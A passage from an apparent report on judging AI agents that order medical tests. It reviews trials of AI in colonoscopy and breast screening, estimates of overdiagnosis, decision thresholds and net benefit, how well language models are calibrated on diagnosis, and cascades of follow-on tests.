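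In 2025, three expert panels worked from the trials and the simulation and reached different conclusions. The BMJ panel made a weak recommendation against routine use (Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025, *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy*). The European endoscopy society voted 13 to 6 for a weak recommendation in favour, limited to screening and surveillance. The American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation either way (Sultan and colleagues, 2025, *AGA Living Clinical Practice Guideline on Computer-Aided Detection–Assisted Colonoscopy*) and plans to update its guideline within one to two years.

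*Same evidence but different recommendations* (2025) attributes the disagreement to uncertain data, differing values and who sat on each panel. The European panel consisted of clinicians, the American panel also included methodologists, and the BMJ panel included both as well as patients. The European majority believed that most well-informed patients would want the software, while the BMJ panel believed that most would not. Neither had a study that asked patients about this trade-off. A committee approving an agent will face the same problem, and it may favour more detection if its only members are specialists who do the procedure.

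England's guidance body, NICE, allows hospitals to use six of the products for four years, provided the companies collect evidence on the size of the extra adenomas detected and on later cancers (*Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps*, 2026).

### AI in breast screening

The largest completed randomised trial of AI in breast screening is MASAI, which assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to the usual reading by two radiologists. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI-supported method. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms in the highest-risk group, and one radiologist read the rest. The software also marked suspicious spots, but radiologists displayed these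 marks only after examining the mammogram themselves. They had instructions to recall every woman in the riskiest 1% unless the alarm was obviously false.

Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group, which was almost the same size. The AI group had 772 false alarms, compared with 765 in the other, and needed 44% fewer readings. These results are unusually good for a detection tool, because more sensitive tests normally raise more false alarms.

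Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, meaning they had grown into the surrounding tissue, and most of these were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. Twenty-one of the extra invasive cancers were faster-growing types, which leaves up to about 32 that were luminal A, usually the slowest-growing type. The other 23 extra cancers were in situ, meaning they were still confined to the milk ducts. About half of these were of the highest grade, and there was no increase in the lowest grade, where overdiagnosis is most likely.

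*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), an expert panel's position paper, takes this as a sign of "genuine clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis". The panel may be right, and the faster-growing cancers are its best evidence. But overdiagnosed cancers are mostly early-stage too, so a cancer's small size alone doesn't show that finding it helped the patient.

A better test is the number of interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds after a mammogram that seemed normal. If the software catches dangerous tumours earlier, there should be fewer of them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the trial's main result in January. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was designed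 to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did. It did not establish a decrease, since chance could easily produce a gap of this size. The headline of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, "Fewer missed cancer cases", is true of the women in the trial, but the result is too uncertain to support it as a general claim.

With AI, radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers in the following two years (82 with AI and 93 without). Two years is too short to tell whether the remaining 65 would have been found at the next screening round or later, or were overdiagnosed.

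The trial also reported higher sensitivity, 80.5% against 73.8%, but this is not independent confirmation, because finding harmless cancers also raises sensitivity. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. Even if the software had prevented no interval cancers and all 76 extra cancers were harmless, sensitivity would have risen to about 78%.

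Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), praised the trial's size and real-world setting but noted that it covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, without long-term outcomes. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that recruitment has started in England for a larger study, which CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) puts at nearly 700,000 women over three years. If about half of the women have their mammograms read without AI, a study of that size could show whether the 12% difference in interval cancers is real.

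### Why the two tools may deserve different verdicts

| Change per 10,000 people when doctors use the AI | Breast screening (MASAI) | Colonoscopy (44 trials and a simulation) |
|---|---|---|
| People with the finding the tool looks for | 14 more with cancer | 800 more with an adenoma |
| False alarms or harmless polyps | about 1 more | 520 more |
| Later cancers | 2 fewer in two years, possibly chance | 11 fewer in ten years, simulated |
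| Deaths | not measured | 2 fewer in ten years, simulated |
| Work for doctors | 44% fewer readings | 635 more people under surveillance, simulated |

The breast software has the stronger case, partly because it saves nearly half of the radiologists' reading. A screening programme could reasonably adopt it for that alone, even if detecting the extra cancers brought no benefit, as long as it did no harm. The colonoscopy software saves no work, makes each examination slightly longer and commits hundreds of people to repeat examinations. Its use is therefore justified only if finding the extra adenomas benefits patients enough to outweigh these burdens, and most of those adenomas are the small kind that rarely becomes cancer.

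However, an overdiagnosis does far more harm in breast screening than in colonoscopy. A doctor removes a harmless polyp in moments during an examination that is taking place anyway, whereas a woman with a harmless breast cancer will usually have surgery and perhaps radiotherapy. The verdict on MASAI would therefore change if most of the 65 turned out to be harmless. For now, the breast software seems a reasonable default that needs longer follow-up, and the colonoscopy software seems an option that patients could reasonably refuse.

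### AI that searches scans already taken

Software can also check scans for diseases unrelated to the reason doctors ordered them. In November 2026, Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication for radiologists, reported that the US regulator had cleared software that both assesses lung nodules on a chest CT and measures calcium in the heart's arteries, a sign of heart disease. An agent with access to a hospital's archive could run such a search over every scan in it.

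Searching existing scans for unrelated disease requires no extra scan or radiation, so a detection score would strongly encourage it. But it deliberately produces incidental findings, and doctors already have plenty. Waite and colleagues report them in 20–40% of all CT and MRI examinations. Because these patients have no symptoms of the disease being searched for, fewer of the findings will be dangerous, and length bias skews them further towards slow-growing disease.

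*Incidental Coronary Artery Calcium* (Sandhu, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the few randomised trials. An algorithm found calcium on the old chest scans of 173 people who had no known heart disease and weren't taking statins, which lower cholesterol. The researchers told half of these patients, and their doctors, about the calcium. Six months later, 51.2% of that half had a prescription for statins, compared with 6.9% of the others, and 15.1% had had further heart tests, compared with 2.3%. Statins prevent heart attacks in people at raised risk, so finding the calcium could plausibly improve health, but the trial was too small and too short to show whether this prevented heart attacks.

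Pancreatic cancer leaves less room for overdiagnosis because it kills most people who get it. Cao, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale pancreatic cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning*, tested their software on 20,530 consecutive patients and reported a sensitivity of 92.9% and a specificity of 99.9%, meaning one false alarm per thousand healthy people. If a hospital ran the software on old scans of 100,000 people, 50 of whom had an undiagnosed tumour, it would find about 46 of the tumours and raise about 100 false alarms. That trade-off could be worthwhile if earlier surgery cures more of the 46 patients, which needs to be established before an agent starts booking follow-up scans.

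### Choosing an outcome and a comparison group

Before looking at any results, an owner should write down which outcome would show that patients benefit. Waite and colleagues describe a 1991 framework that can help with this choice. Its six levels, in order, are image quality, diagnostic accuracy, effect on the doctor's thinking, effect on treatment, benefit to the patient and benefit to society. Success at one level is necessary for success at the next but doesn't guarantee it. The polyp trials mostly stop at diagnostic accuracy, while the calcium trial reached effect on treatment.

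Reaching the fifth rung can take a decade, so an owner will often need an earlier measure. A useful rule is to pick an outcome that harmless findings cannot improve. This rules out detection counts, the share of cases caught early, five-year survival and even sensitivity, but allows the number of advanced cancers per 10,000 people and the number of interval cancers.

The ScreenTrustMRI trial used an outcome of this kind, and of these trials it is the closest to an agent that orders tests. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that software picked out 1,315 women who had normal mammograms but a high predicted risk, and the researchers compared those who had an extra MRI scan with those who didn't. They counted "early detection failures", meaning interval cancers, invasive tumours over 15 mm and cancers that had reached the lymph nodes. Over 27 months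 there were 4.8 per 1,000 women with the MRI and 26.1 per 1,000 without. If the groups were about equal in size, that is roughly 3 women against 17, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but the difference is large. This is evidence that an AI can sometimes choose extra tests well.

The comparison group matters as much as the outcome. A difference between this year and last year may not be due to the agent, because scanners, patients and guidelines also change. Wiener and colleagues could rely on such a comparison only because the change was so large. Randomly assigning patients to care with or without the agent is best. If that is impractical, a hospital can switch the agent on in some clinics before others, choosing the order at random.

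An owner should next ask for a breakdown by type and size, as in MASAI, of the extra findings alone, because an average over all findings can hide them. If an agent adds a hundred tiny nodules to a thousand serious cancers, the average finding will still look serious.

### Estimating the overdiagnosed share

The most direct method is to wait and count the diagnoses. In the earlier example of 10,000 people, policy A tested the 1,000 who looked most worrying and policy B tested everyone. Suppose a hospital tried each policy on a separate group of 10,000 and waited until everyone with the real disease had been diagnosed, through the test or through symptoms. Group A would have 60 recorded cases, with 50 real and 10 harmless. Group B would have 145 cases, with 50 real and 95 harmless. The difference of 85 is how many more people policy B overdiagnosed.

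Even with perfect data like these, researchers could correctly publish very different percentages. The 85 are 91% of the 93 extra detections, 59% of all 143 detections under B, and less than 1% of the people tested. Anyone comparing estimates should check what each is a percentage of before concluding that they conflict.

Estimates of overdiagnosis from real data disagree for further reasons. If researchers stop counting too soon, they mistake cases that were only found early for overdiagnosis, and their estimate is too high. The estimate is too low if the comparison group starts getting the test as well, because its count then catches up.

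Estimates of overdiagnosis in breast screening vary widely. Allegretto's *Breast cancer overdiagnosis not as prevalent as thought* reports an estimate by Mark Ryser's team that about 15% of the cancers found by screening every two years between the ages of 50 and 74 are overdiagnosed, half of some widely cited figures. Allegretto's *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening* reports an estimate of 3.7% for the British programme by Oleg Blyuss's team.

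Ryser's team modelled how tumours grow, which requires assuming how many never progress. Nobody can observe this directly, because doctors treat nearly every cancer they find. The team estimated that more than half of the overdiagnosed cancers would have progressed, but the women would have died of something else first. The share of detected cancers that are overdiagnosed therefore rises with age, so a figure for 55-year-olds is of little use for judging an agent that orders scans for 80-year-olds.

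Autopsies can also help, because they show how much disease people carry without ever knowing it. The amount found depends on how thoroughly pathologists look. *Prevalence of Differentiated Thyroid Cancer in Autopsy Studies Over Six Decades* (Furuya-Kanamori et al., 2016) reports thyroid cancer in 4.1% of bodies when pathologists examined part of the gland and 11.2% when they examined all of it. An agent that orders more sensitive scans is similarly finding disease that people could have carried without ever knowing it.

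None of these percentages can be applied directly to the extra cancers a new tool finds, because they describe the average cancer found by existing methods. The tool adds cancers that those methods missed, and these may well be harmless more often, so it is safer to try a range. If the 3.7% estimate applied to MASAI's 76 extra cancers, about 3 would be harmless, and at 15% about 11 would be. Ignoring chance, the highest number of harmless cancers consistent with the data so far is 65. If 3 were harmless, most programmes would want the software for its detections alone. If 65 were, about six women would have been treated needlessly for each interval cancer avoided, and a programme might keep the software to save reading time but require stronger suspicion before recalling women.

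## Setting the probability at which an order is justified

The threshold probability is the probability of disease above which acting does more good than harm. A screening programme raises this threshold when it requires stronger suspicion before recalling women. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a formula for it in 1975. To use the formula with an agent, the owner has to decide how bad a needless order is compared with failing to place a needed one, and the agent has to estimate probabilities reasonably well.

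### The threshold rule

Let p be the probability that a patient has a condition. Acting on someone who has it brings a benefit B, and acting on someone who doesn't have it does a harm H, both compared with doing nothing. The expected gain from acting is p·B − (1 − p)·H, which is positive when

p > H / (H + B)

If the benefit of treating a sick patient (B) is nine times the harm of treating a healthy one (H), the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Only the ratio of H to B matters, so neither needs an absolute value. If treatment does no good, B is zero and the threshold is 100%, so no amount of suspicion justifies acting.

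Thresholds differ widely between conditions. Doctors may treat malaria even when it is fairly unlikely, because it can kill quickly, but they want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious patch in the lung (*Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* uses both examples).

Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, rearrange the formula for cases where H and B are hard to quantify. They start from p and calculate (1 − p)/p, which is how many times worse under-treating must be than over-treating to justify treatment. In their example, a healthy 40-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with chest pain, and a routine urine test finds bacteria. She has no urinary symptoms and about a 6% chance of developing any. Antibiotics would be justified only if leaving her untreated were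 about 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly. Nixon and colleagues doubt that it is, and would wait. A doctor reviewing an agent's orders may find this ratio easier to judge than the 6% probability.

### When a test can change the decision

The 1975 formula assumes that no further tests are available. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) extended it to tests, which are worth doing only in a middle range of probabilities. Below that range, the disease would be too unlikely to treat even after a positive result, and above it, the disease would be likely enough to treat even after a negative one.

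de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, give the formulas for the two limits. Se is the test's sensitivity, and Sp is its specificity, the share of people without the condition who test negative:

lower limit = (1 − Sp)·H / [(1 − Sp)·H + Se·B]

upper limit = Sp·H / [Sp·H + (1 − Se)·B]

With a treatment threshold of 10% and a test that is 90% sensitive and 90% specific, the limits are 1.2% and 50%. A positive result raises a patient's probability from 1.2% to 10%, and a negative result lowers it from 50% to 10%.

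The value of information is the average improvement from seeing the result before deciding. Outside the two limits it is zero, because the doctor would do the same thing whatever the result. In this example it peaks at 0.72 H for a patient at exactly 10%, where treating and not treating are equally good without the result.

Any harm from the test itself reduces this value and narrows the range of probabilities that justify testing. If the test does a tenth as much harm as a needless treatment, testing is worthwhile only for patients whose probability of disease is between 2.4% and 44%. If it does more than 0.72 times as much harm, testing isn't worthwhile for any patient.

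Many real orders look doubtful by this standard. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 553 American primary care practitioners about a patient who might have pneumonia. 99.6% would give antibiotics after a chest X-ray that showed pneumonia, but 72.5% would also give them after a clear one. For most of them, the X-ray could not have changed whether they gave antibiotics.

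Waite and colleagues cite a study of injured patients in which CT scans ordered out of fear of liability changed the management of only 2.2% of the patients who had them. The scans may still have been justified, because a 2.2% chance of finding a life-threatening injury could be well above the threshold. They also cite a meta-analysis of 14 randomised trials in which testing did very little to reassure patients who were unlikely to be seriously ill, so counting reassurance as a benefit would probably add little to the case for testing such patients.

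*The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* (Mungan) shows that the two-limit model is also biased towards recommending too few tests, because it treats every result as positive or negative when many tests return a number. For instance, if a patient has a 60% probability of disease, an ordinary negative result wouldn't rule out treatment, but an exceptionally low reading might.

An agent can apply the same check by working out what it would do after each possible result and skipping the test if it would do the same thing in every case. This is stricter than choosing the test expected to shift its beliefs most, because a large shift can still leave the decision unchanged. The agent in *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) chooses tests by how much it expects them to shift its beliefs.

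### Applying the threshold to the two policies

In the two-policy example, testing the 1,000 most worrying people found important disease in 40 of them (4%), and the 9,000 further tests under policy B found it in 8 (0.09%). Here the action is the test itself, so H is the harm of a needless test and B is the benefit of a useful finding. If H is 1/199 of B, the threshold is 0.5%, which is well below the rate in the first group but well above the rate in the second.

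The result doesn't depend much on the figure of 199. By Nixon's ratio, the first 1,000 tests are justified if a useful finding is worth more than 24 needless tests, and the next 9,000 only if it is worth more than 1,124.

An owner should apply the threshold to the additional orders, not to the average across all orders. Policy B finds important disease in 0.48% of the people it tests, so on average it would pass a threshold of 0.4%, even though nine-tenths of its tests would do more harm than good.

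### What a positive result means when disease is rare

Suppose an agent orders a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity for 10,000 people, of whom 0.5% have the disease. The test comes back positive for 45 of the 50 people with the disease and 995 of the 9,950 without it. Only 45 of the 1,040 positive results, or about 4%, are true positives.

If the treatment threshold is 10%, a positive result therefore doesn't justify treatment, so the test was not worth ordering, as the lower limit of 1.2% already implied. The test might still be worthwhile if a positive result led to a step with a much lower threshold, such as a cheap and harmless second test.

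Clinicians often get this calculation wrong. Morgan and colleagues asked clinicians how likely a person with a positive result is to have a disease that affects 1 in 1,000 people, if the test has 100% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The median answer was 95%, but the correct answer is 2%. A reviewer who makes this mistake will approve nearly every follow-up order an agent proposes.

### Net benefit and decision curves

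An owner comparing two agents needs to combine useful findings and needless orders in one number. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, introduced a way to do this that takes the exchange rate between them from the threshold:

net benefit = (true positives / N) − (false positives / N) × threshold / (1 − threshold)

N is the number of people in the population, including those the agent leaves alone. At a threshold of 10%, the last factor is 1/9, so nine needless interventions cancel out one useful one.

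*Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) gives an example with 100 men who may need a prostate biopsy, 25 of whom have a dangerous cancer. Using a new blood marker to choose whom to biopsy would lead to 72 biopsies and find 22 of the cancers. At a 10% threshold, nine needless biopsies cancel out one cancer found. Biopsying everyone then has a net benefit of 25 − 75/9, or 16.7 per 100 men, and using the marker is slightly worse, at 22 − 50/9, or 16.4. At a 20% threshold, four needless biopsies cancel out one cancer found, and using the marker is better, at 9.5 compared with 6.3.

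A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold. The table below lists net benefit by threshold for the two testing policies, counting each test that finds important disease as a true positive and every other test as a false positive. Testing nobody always has a net benefit of zero.

| Threshold | Needless tests that cancel out one useful finding | Policy A, net benefit per 10,000 people | Policy B, net benefit per 10,000 people |
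|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1,999 | 39.5 | 43.0 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 39.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.5% | 199 | 35.2 | −2.0 |
| 2% | 49 | 20.4 | −155.1 |
| 5% | 19 | −10.5 | −475.8 |

Policy A is the best choice at any threshold between about 0.09% and 4%. People who choose different thresholds within that range can therefore agree on the policy. At a threshold of 0.5%, policy B is worse than testing nobody, even though its detection score was almost three times policy A's.

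An owner can't use a decision curve to choose the threshold. Thinking otherwise is a frequent and fundamental misunderstanding, according to *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019). The owner has to choose a reasonable range of thresholds first and then see which agent does best across it. If an agent's risk estimate depends on a burdensome test, the owner should also subtract the harm of that test from the agent's net benefit. For example, someone who would accept at most 30 MRI scans to find one dangerous cancer subtracts 1/30, or about 3.3 per 100 people scanned.

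### Who should set H and B

The threshold depends partly on facts that trials can provide. In their 2019 guide, Vickers and colleagues consider a drug that prevents heart attacks but causes a side effect as bad as a heart attack in 1% of patients. If the drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth, it is worth taking only for patients whose risk is above 10%. If it cuts the risk by a fifth, the threshold falls to 5%.

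The rest is a value judgment. The 2016 paper quotes a urologist who would do at most 10 biopsies to find one dangerous cancer, which is a threshold of 10% risk, but can imagine colleagues acting at 6% or 7%. The urologist rules out biopsies when the risk is below 5%, partly because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection, and doubts that many patients would refuse one when it is above 20%. A committee could set a range of thresholds for each of an agent's main orders in this way, and patients could then choose within it.

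Clinicians' instinctive thresholds can be far from the calculated ones, so they are not a safe substitute. For pulmonary tuberculosis, de Rooij and colleagues report that clinicians said they would start treatment at a probability of 20–50%, while calculations from the harms of the disease and the drugs gave 2–3%. The gap may arise because clinicians mind a death caused by needless treatment more than a death from untreated disease. An agent that copied their instinct might leave many people untreated who would benefit. For tests, the fear of missing something probably lowers the instinctive threshold instead.

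It therefore seems best for clinicians and patients to set the range together, using trial data where there is any, and to publish it before the agent starts work. Neither the vendor nor the finance department should set it alone, because neither bears the harm of a needless test or a missed disease.

### How well clinicians estimate p

A correct threshold helps only if the probability compared with it is also about right. Morgan and colleagues found large overestimates in all four of their clinical scenarios:

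| Condition in the scenario | Median estimate before testing | Evidence | Median estimate after a positive test | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 80% | 25–42% | 95% | 46–65% |
| Breast cancer | 5% | 0.2–0.3% | 50% | 3–9% |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart | 10% | 1–4.4% | 70% | 2–11% |
| Urinary infection | 20% | 0–1% | 80% | 0–8.3% |

About half of the respondents were still in training, but the fully trained physicians did little better. In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, 414 family physicians in Istanbul also overestimated the probability of the diagnosis in all six scenarios.

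Nixon and colleagues suggest that the practitioners in Morgan's survey may have known the probabilities but answered a different question. A doctor who would hate to miss a cancer may say 5% to mean "worth checking". They calculate that the answers would make sense if the practitioners thought under-treating was about 16 to 21 times as bad as over-treating, which is close to what an older study of pneumonia implies. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, an agent trained on doctors' estimates would learn probabilities that already reflect the harm of under-treating, and comparing them with a low threshold would count that harm twice.

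### How well language models estimate p

A model is calibrated if the things it calls 20% likely are true about 20% of the time. The best recent models are well calibrated, at least on exam questions and written cases. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, 2026) tested several models in October 2026. On exam questions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave its answers an average probability of 98.8% and got 99.4% right. On 52 difficult diagnostic cases, its average probability was 81.4% and it got 76.9% right.

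Good calibration on one task did not carry over to another. Jev, a model that returns a probability for each listed answer instead of writing text, was almost perfectly calibrated on the exam. On the diagnostic cases, it gave its answers an average probability of 65.9% but got 50% right. Microsoft-Decision-1, a model of the same type, gave an average of 73.0% and got 40.4% right.

Models also have trouble when the right answer isn't on their list. In 18 further cases, Madrid-García and colleagues made "none of the above" the correct option, and GPT-6 Sol never chose it. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of older models. GPT-5 was slightly underconfident on ordinary questions, but when the researchers replaced the correct answer with "insufficient information", some models kept choosing wrong answers with high confidence. An agent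 that leaves the true diagnosis off its list will divide that diagnosis's probability among the others and may order tests for all of them.

There is less evidence from real patients. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* reports a language model's estimates of the risk that patients with a brain haemorrhage would later lose blood supply to part of the brain. The estimates showed no clear bias in the first two phases of care. In the third, they were somewhat too high, and a stated 30% corresponded to a real risk of about 24%. The practitioners in Morgan's survey were much further off, though on a different task.

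None of these studies tested the very low probabilities at which many ordering decisions are made. GPT-6 Sol's average calibration error on the exam was about 1.5 percentage points, which is excellent for an exam but three times the 0.5% threshold in the example. If a hospital has a validated risk model for a condition, the agent should probably take p from that model. *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* found that conventional models trained on local records beat older GPT models at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

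*Aletheia* (2026), a diagnostic system for clinics with few resources, shows doctors a ranked list instead of probabilities because its probabilities were poorly calibrated, especially for critical conditions. A ranked list is sensible for software that advises a doctor, but an agent that orders tests needs a probability to compare with the threshold.

An agent may not act on its probability estimate, even when the estimate is good. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) showed nine models the findings of a case one at a time, and after each finding the model could wait or commit to a diagnosis. Models still waiting when the evidence became sufficient already gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 70–86%. Yet some models usually committed before that point, and others often kept waiting after it. When the researchers turned on step-by-step reasoning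 in seven of the models, those seven committed too early in 94–99.7% of cases.

These models couldn't order anything, but an agent would order too few tests if it committed so early and too many if it kept waiting. Having ordinary software compare p with the threshold is therefore safer than leaving the comparison to the model.

### How a wrong p defeats a correct threshold

Suppose an agent uses the correct threshold of 0.5% but overestimates every small probability sixfold. It puts the 9,000 lower-risk people at about 0.53% on average instead of 0.09%. If it treats them as one group, it tests them all, which is policy B. Its effective threshold is 0.08%, although the setting the committee approved is still 0.5%. The practitioners in Morgan's survey overestimated the risk of breast cancer about twentyfold. An agent that did the same would have an effective threshold of about 0.025%.

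Underestimates do similar damage. An agent that divided every probability by nine would put the 1,000 higher-risk people at 0.44%, below the 0.5% threshold, so it would test nobody and miss all 40 useful findings. Net benefit would fall from 35.2 to zero. The agent that overestimates has a net benefit of −2.0, so an owner can't avoid harm by preferring errors in one direction.

Raising the threshold sixfold would correct a sixfold overestimate only if the agent overestimated every condition by the same factor, and Jev's results suggest that it may not. A better remedy is to recalibrate. The hospital groups past patients by the probability the agent gave them, finds the share of each group that had the condition, and uses that share in place of the agent's figure. This takes a lot of data when the condition is rare, since 10,000 patients with a true risk of 0.5% include only about 50 cases.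 The hospital also has to follow up patients the agent did not test, or it will miss those whose risk the agent underestimated.

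## Estimating what one order sets off

In the threshold formula, the harm of a needless test (H) should include the harm from whatever the test leads to. An unclear scan may lead to a second scan, a specialist visit and a biopsy, so a supervisor who counts only the first scan will set the threshold too low. Doctors call such a chain a cascade, a term that goes back to *The cascade effect in the clinical care of patients* (Mold and Stein, 1986). Most orders lead to nothing further and a few lead to a great deal, although the word suggests a sequence that nobody can stop.

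### ECGs before cataract surgery

Older people have many tests anyway, so a simple count of what happens after an order exaggerates its effect. Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues (2019) used a comparison group to avoid this in *Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Low-Value Preoperative Electrocardiogram*. They studied 110,183 people aged 66 or over with no known heart disease who had cataract surgery and were on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people. Of these, 12,408 had an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, before the operation. There is good evidence that routine testing before this low-risk surgery doesn't improve outcomes.

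Over the next 90 days, patients who got an ECG had 50.4 heart-related events per 100 people, counting tests, treatments, specialist visits, hospital stays and new diagnoses, compared with 37.0 for patients who didn't. After adjustment for age, other illnesses and similar differences, the ECG group had 10.9 extra events per 100 people, of which 8.0 were tests. A stricter count, which excluded heart tests done before the operation because doctors might have planned them anyway, found 5.1 extra events per 100 people.

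The extra events cost up to $565 per patient, while the ECG itself cost a little over $50. Nationally, they cost about $35 million a year, on top of $3.3 million for the ECGs. About 84% of the ECG patients had no events, but a quarter of the rest had four or more.

Some of the difference may not be due to the ECG. Doctors may have ordered it for patients who seemed less healthy. The ECG group's total Medicare spending was $1,707 per person higher, far more than the heart-related events explain. The insurance claims also don't show which follow-on services helped patients.

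### What doctors report

In *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings in a US National Survey*, Ganguli, Simpkin and colleagues (2019) asked American internists (specialists in adult medicine) about cascades that began with an incidental finding. Of the 376 who gave usable answers (a response rate of 44.7%), 99.4% had seen such a cascade.

Among the doctors, 90.9% had seen at least one cascade that uncovered something important and treatable, such as a cancer. But more doctors saw fruitless cascades at least monthly (31.1%) than saw useful ones that often (14.8%).

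Most doctors (86.7%) reported that cascades had harmed their patients. They most often mentioned psychological harm (68.4%), the burden of treatment (65.4%) and cost (57.5%), while 15.6% reported physical harm. Many doctors (69.1%) also reported wasted time and effort of their own. Because the doctors were relying on memory, and people remember dramatic cases best, the percentages are a better guide to the kinds of harm than to how often each occurs.

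A third of the doctors said the first test in their latest cascade may not have been appropriate. Their reasons for pursuing the finding included its apparent importance (59.1%), local norms (43.7%) and fear of a lawsuit (30.8%).

### Incidental findings in emergency departments

An agent working in an emergency department would often encounter incidental findings. *Report-Documented Frequency and Spectrum of Incidental Findings on Emergency Abdominopelvic Computed Tomography* (Dhayihi, Abutaleb and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 705 emergency CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at a Saudi hospital and found at least one incidental finding in 19.6% of the reports. It cites a meta-analysis of 69 studies that put the figure for emergency CT at 31.3%. Kelly, Heeney and colleagues (2015) found incidental findings in 700 of 1,155 patients (61%) at a teaching hospital. Kelly's patients were older, and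 studies also differ in what they count.

Far fewer of these findings lead to further orders. In the Saudi study, radiologists recommended follow-up for 48 patients, or about 7% of those scanned.

Cancers are much rarer. Takayasu, Miyamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Incidental Malignancies in the Emergency Department*, found 25 incidental cancers in 15,347 emergency CT reports from a Japanese hospital, or 0.16%. Emergency doctors had overlooked 9 of the 25, which were identified only through the radiologists' formal reports. Together, the Saudi and Japanese rates imply about 42 patients with recommended follow-up for each incidental cancer. This estimate is very rough because the hospitals have different patients and follow-up also catches other dangerous conditions, such as aneurysms.

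The odds that an incidental finding is malignant depend heavily on the organ. A review summarised in AAFP's *Patient-Oriented Evidence That Matters* found that 42% of incidental breast findings were malignant, compared with about a quarter of those in the kidney, thyroid or ovary. Even a malignant finding may be an overdiagnosis, as the Korean thyroid cancers showed. *Neoplastic Incidentalomas in the Emergency Department* (Nasta, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 15–20% of the suspected tumours found at an Italian emergency department could be overdiagnosed, though its count includes tumours that may have caused the patient's symptoms.

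### A simple model

Let R be the average number of further orders that each order directly leads to. One first order then leads to R orders, which lead to R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the first order, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

If R is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and orders keep coming until something outside the model stops them, such as a fully booked scanner or a patient who refuses more tests. The same arithmetic applies to outbreaks of infection, where R is the number of people each patient infects.

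Suppose a hospital's doctors place 100 first orders a month and R is 0.3. These lead to 30 more orders, then 9, then about 3, and so on, for a total of about 143. An agent then takes over, placing 150 first orders a month with an R of 0.6. These lead to 90 more orders, then 54, then about 32, and so on, for a total of 375. First orders have risen by half, but follow-on orders have risen from about 43 to 225. Most of the increase in the total comes from the higher R, since 150 first orders with R still at 0.3 would give a total of about 214.

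An error in R changes the total most when R is high. Raising R from 0.3 to 0.4 increases the total per 100 first orders from 143 to 167, but raising R from 0.8 to 0.9 increases it from 500 to 1,000.

Cascade studies usually count everything that follows a test, including follow-ups to follow-ups. If that count is D per first order, then D = R/(1 − R), so R = D/(1 + D). Two more studies allow comparison across tests and health systems. *Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades Following Low-Value Preoperative Electrocardiogram* (Pickering, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) covers low-risk US veterans having minor surgery. *Assessment of Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Routine Testing* (Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues, 2020) covers 75,275 healthy Medicare patients who had a yearly check-up.

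| Test | Patients | Extra events per 100 people tested | Implied R |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECG before cataract surgery | Medicare | 5.1 to 10.9 | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| ECG before low-risk surgery | Veterans | 52.4 | 0.34 |
| Chest X-ray before low- or intermediate-risk surgery | Veterans | 61.9 | 0.38 |
| ECG at a check-up | Medicare | 6.1 | 0.06 |
| Urine test at a check-up | Medicare | 5.4 | 0.05 |
| Thyroid blood test at a check-up | Medicare | −1.0 | none detected |

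The implied values of R are slightly too high where the counts include new diagnoses, which aren't orders. A larger problem is that the estimates for the ECG differ widely, with an R of 0.34 among veterans and at most 0.10 among Medicare patients. The studies differ in their patients and in which services they counted as part of a cascade, so it's hard to say how much of the gap is real. A hospital that used a published R could easily be wrong by a factor of three or more.

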